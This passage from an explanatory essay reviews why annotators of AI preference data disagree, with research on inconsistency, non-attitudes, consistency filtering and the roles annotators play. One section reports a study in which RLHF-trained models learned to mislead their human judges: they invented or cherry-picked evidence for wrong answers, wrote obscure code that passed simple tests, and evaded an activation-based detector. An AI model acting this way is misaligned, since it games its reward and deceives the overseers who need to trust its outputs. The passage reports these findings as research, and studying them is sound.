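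The simulated annotators behaved as NUTMEG assumes, and the method was given each annotator's group. Real groups are harder to define. In *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people rate how harmful 150 prompts were, and recorded the raters' demographics, values and experience. These traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included. Most of the variance was between prompts, which traits alone can't explain, but the figures still suggest that people of the same age, education and politics often rate harm differently. Small groups are also hard to observe. If a fifth of annotators belong to a minority and each item gets five random labels, about a third of the items have no label from the minority.

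### Disagreements that are mistakes

Some dissenting labels reflect an annotator's inconsistency rather than a point of view. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time, across four language tasks.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement by reading samples of disputed pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two data sets that Huang and colleagues used. A pair could have several causes. These were the most common ones:

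| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

The last row counts disputes over replies that contained errors, which some annotators may have missed and others may have considered minor, so it is not the share of labels that were wrong. Carelessness is probably more common than the table shows, because the researchers inferred the causes from the replies. If someone clicked without reading and one reply was longer, the dispute would look like one about length. The researchers agreed moderately with each other on the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

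Asking annotators for their reasons gives better evidence. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label. They then read all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense. A label is probably a mistake if the annotator who gave it later rejects their own explanation, and probably a legitimate reading if the other annotators accept the explanation. This took 7,732 judgements, about 15 per pair, so a company could afford it only for a sample.

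### Answers without a settled preference

An annotator may also have no real opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of research in which people readily answered survey questions on which they had no view. They distinguish four kinds of answer:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer that someone gives only because the task demands one.
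- A *constructed preference* is one that someone forms on the spot, from whatever the wording brings to mind.
- A *measurement artefact* comes from a fault in the task or from misreading it.
- A *genuine preference* stays much the same over time and across different wordings.

To tell them apart, a company can show the same item again later, reword it, reverse the order of the replies, or compare answers to different items that involve the same value. These checks don't detect annotators who understand the question differently. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will look consistent.

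Ghafouri and colleagues tried some of these checks on two existing data sets. One was PRISM, where people score chatbot replies from 1 to 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone had given the same reply scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored a chatbot's answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Since they looked only at inconsistent scores, these counts don't show how common non-attitudes are among all answers.

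Their estimates of how often people are inconsistent also need careful interpretation. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs of nearly identical items had scores at least 15 points apart. The paper also reports that the typical annotator was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, but that figure seems to come from a much larger pool of pairs matched on prompt but not on reply, and different replies to the same prompt can deserve different scores.

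The PluriHarms data include three pairs of prompts that a single researcher judged to be the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. One pair is debatable, because only one version excludes exploiting the weaknesses in question.

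A confusion matrix doesn't represent this kind of instability well. Someone can have firm views on privacy and none on greetings, but the matrix averages over both. Inconsistency also seems to depend more on the topic than on the annotator. When Ghafouri and colleagues modelled it in PluriHarms, differences between topics accounted for over four times as much variance as differences between annotators.

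### What filtering for consistency assumes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. They measured consistency by dividing the variance of each annotator's ratings on a topic by the variance of that annotator's ratings on random sets of prompts, then split the annotators at the median ratio. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average.

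To count reversals, Li and colleagues drew panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Panels from the more consistent half disagreed with panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did on 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators changed only about 11% of the verdicts. Removing a random half would change some verdicts too, because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts.

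A more serious problem is that the ratio measures consistency only if prompts on one topic deserve similar ratings. Li and colleagues built PluriHarms from prompts that range from benign to clearly harmful within the same topic. Suppose Ivan gives 90 to every prompt about self-injury and 20 to every prompt about money, while Jia gives 90 to dangerous requests and 10 to innocent ones on every topic. Ivan's ratio is 0, or perfectly consistent. Jia's is about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. The filter would keep Ivan and drop Jia, although only Jia's ratings depend on how dangerous the request is.

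This could also explain why the "consistent" annotators were stricter. Someone who reacts to sensitive topics will rate even innocent questions about them as harmful. The filter excludes lenient raters, so a company that uses it makes its product stricter without deciding to. It probably doesn't exclude a particular demographic group, since age, politics and other traits hardly predicted the ratio.

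Repeated items are a fairer test, because the company doesn't need to assume which prompts are alike. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, and estimate that a 5% rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves reward models.

### Mistakes that nearly everyone makes

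If nearly all annotators trust the same fluent but wrong answer, they agree with one another and give the same judgment when asked again. Majority voting, confusion matrices and repeated items therefore don't detect the mistake.

RLHF can make such mistakes more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge a model's answers before and after this training. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had answered a question about a long passage correctly. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests. The researchers trained one model on the reading task with two different reward models, and another on programming. Correctness barely improved, but people made more mistakes in judging the answers:

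| Task and reward | People's error rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of this task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training with the task-specific reward, people accepted its answer 41% of the time before training and 65% after. The trained model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers. The programming model had learned to write code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tend to try.

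Voting magnifies this change. If every wrong answer were equally likely to fool each reader and readers erred independently, a majority vote of five readers would have accepted 33% of the wrong answers before training and 77% after. Some answers are more convincing than others, so these figures are only a rough guide.

The programming results also show how much people's mistakes overlapped. The correlation between people's verdicts and the correct answers was 0.49. If their mistakes had been independent, the correlation between two people's verdicts would have been about 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24, but it was 0.63. A method that infers accuracy from agreement would take the square root of 0.63 and estimate each person's correlation with the correct answers at 0.79.

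The experiment used small models and strict time limits, so it doesn't show how large the effect is with current models or unhurried experts. But companies that collect preferences cheaply also use annotators who have little time.

### Evidence from outside the crowd

Wen and colleagues could detect these mistakes because they had better evidence than their evaluators had. They used answers that three to five people had agreed on without a time limit for the reading questions, and an average of 34 tests for each program. A company can get similar evidence from experts, from search engines and other tools, or by training on tasks whose answers software can check.

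Each of these sources has gaps. The programming model's reward came from real tests, but only the two simplest ones for each problem, and training led the model to write incorrect programs that passed them. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write such code, but here it did no better than chance.

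Experts should also check comparisons on which the annotators agreed, because a company that sends them only disputed cases will never find the mistakes that every annotator makes. In the panel of nine AI judges described earlier, 9% of the unanimous answers were wrong. At that rate, a random sample of 32 unanimous answers would have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer. Estimating the rate accurately would take several hundred checks.

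### What annotators are there to do

Whether a dissenting label is an error depends on why the company asked. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, they may supply evidence, or they may hold authority to decide how the system should behave. Evidence can be about a fact or about what a community thinks. The roles call for different people and give a seven-to-three split different meanings:

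| Annotators' role | Whom to choose | What a seven-to-three split means |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | people who judge as the designers would | some annotators misjudged what the designers want |
| Evidence about a fact | people who know the subject | at least three annotators are wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | a representative sample | about 70% hold one view and 30% the other |
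| Authority | a random, representative group | the group needs a fair rule for deciding |

Dawid and Skene's model works best when labels are evidence about a fact. It can also serve a company that wants annotators to apply its designers' judgement to more items, provided that the designers label some items themselves. In that case, if seven of ten annotators choose one answer and three choose another, the three could be right, since only the designers' view counts. If the company instead wants to learn a community's views, the result should be the 70% itself, and a method that turns it into near-certainty destroys that information.

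When annotators have the authority to decide, the choice of rule is a question of fairness. Coyne notes that people often accept majority rule even when they lose, particularly if they can expect to win on other issues. The three annotators in the example lose all 400 disputes, so this defence of majority voting doesn't apply to them.

Coyne treats agreement between annotators as a reasonable check when they supply evidence about facts. In the programming results, however, people agreed with one another much more than their accuracy could explain, so agreement there is useful only alongside evidence from outside the crowd.

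The annotators' role also determines what counts as a shared mistake. Annotators in PluriHarms tended to rate prompts involving psychological harm as less harmful than prompts involving immediate physical danger. If their job is to supply facts about harm, they may be underestimating psychological harm, and the company should ask clinicians. The lower ratings aren't a mistake if the annotators have the authority to set the standard, because their ratings then define it.

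Developers often leave the annotators' role unclear. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, but some of their instructions asked for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" replies without saying by whose standards. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain the low agreement in preference data, because annotators end up answering different questions. An annotator model would record the resulting disagreement as error.

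Coyne recommends assigning roles by the kind of question. Annotators would supply evidence about whether a dose of medicine is correct and whether the community finds a word offensive. They would extend the designers' judgement on tone, which is the company's choice. A representative group would have authority over whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy. The developer must still combine the results into one reward. When a reply is accurate but offensive, someone has to decide which matters more, and Coyne points out that this raises the question of roles again.
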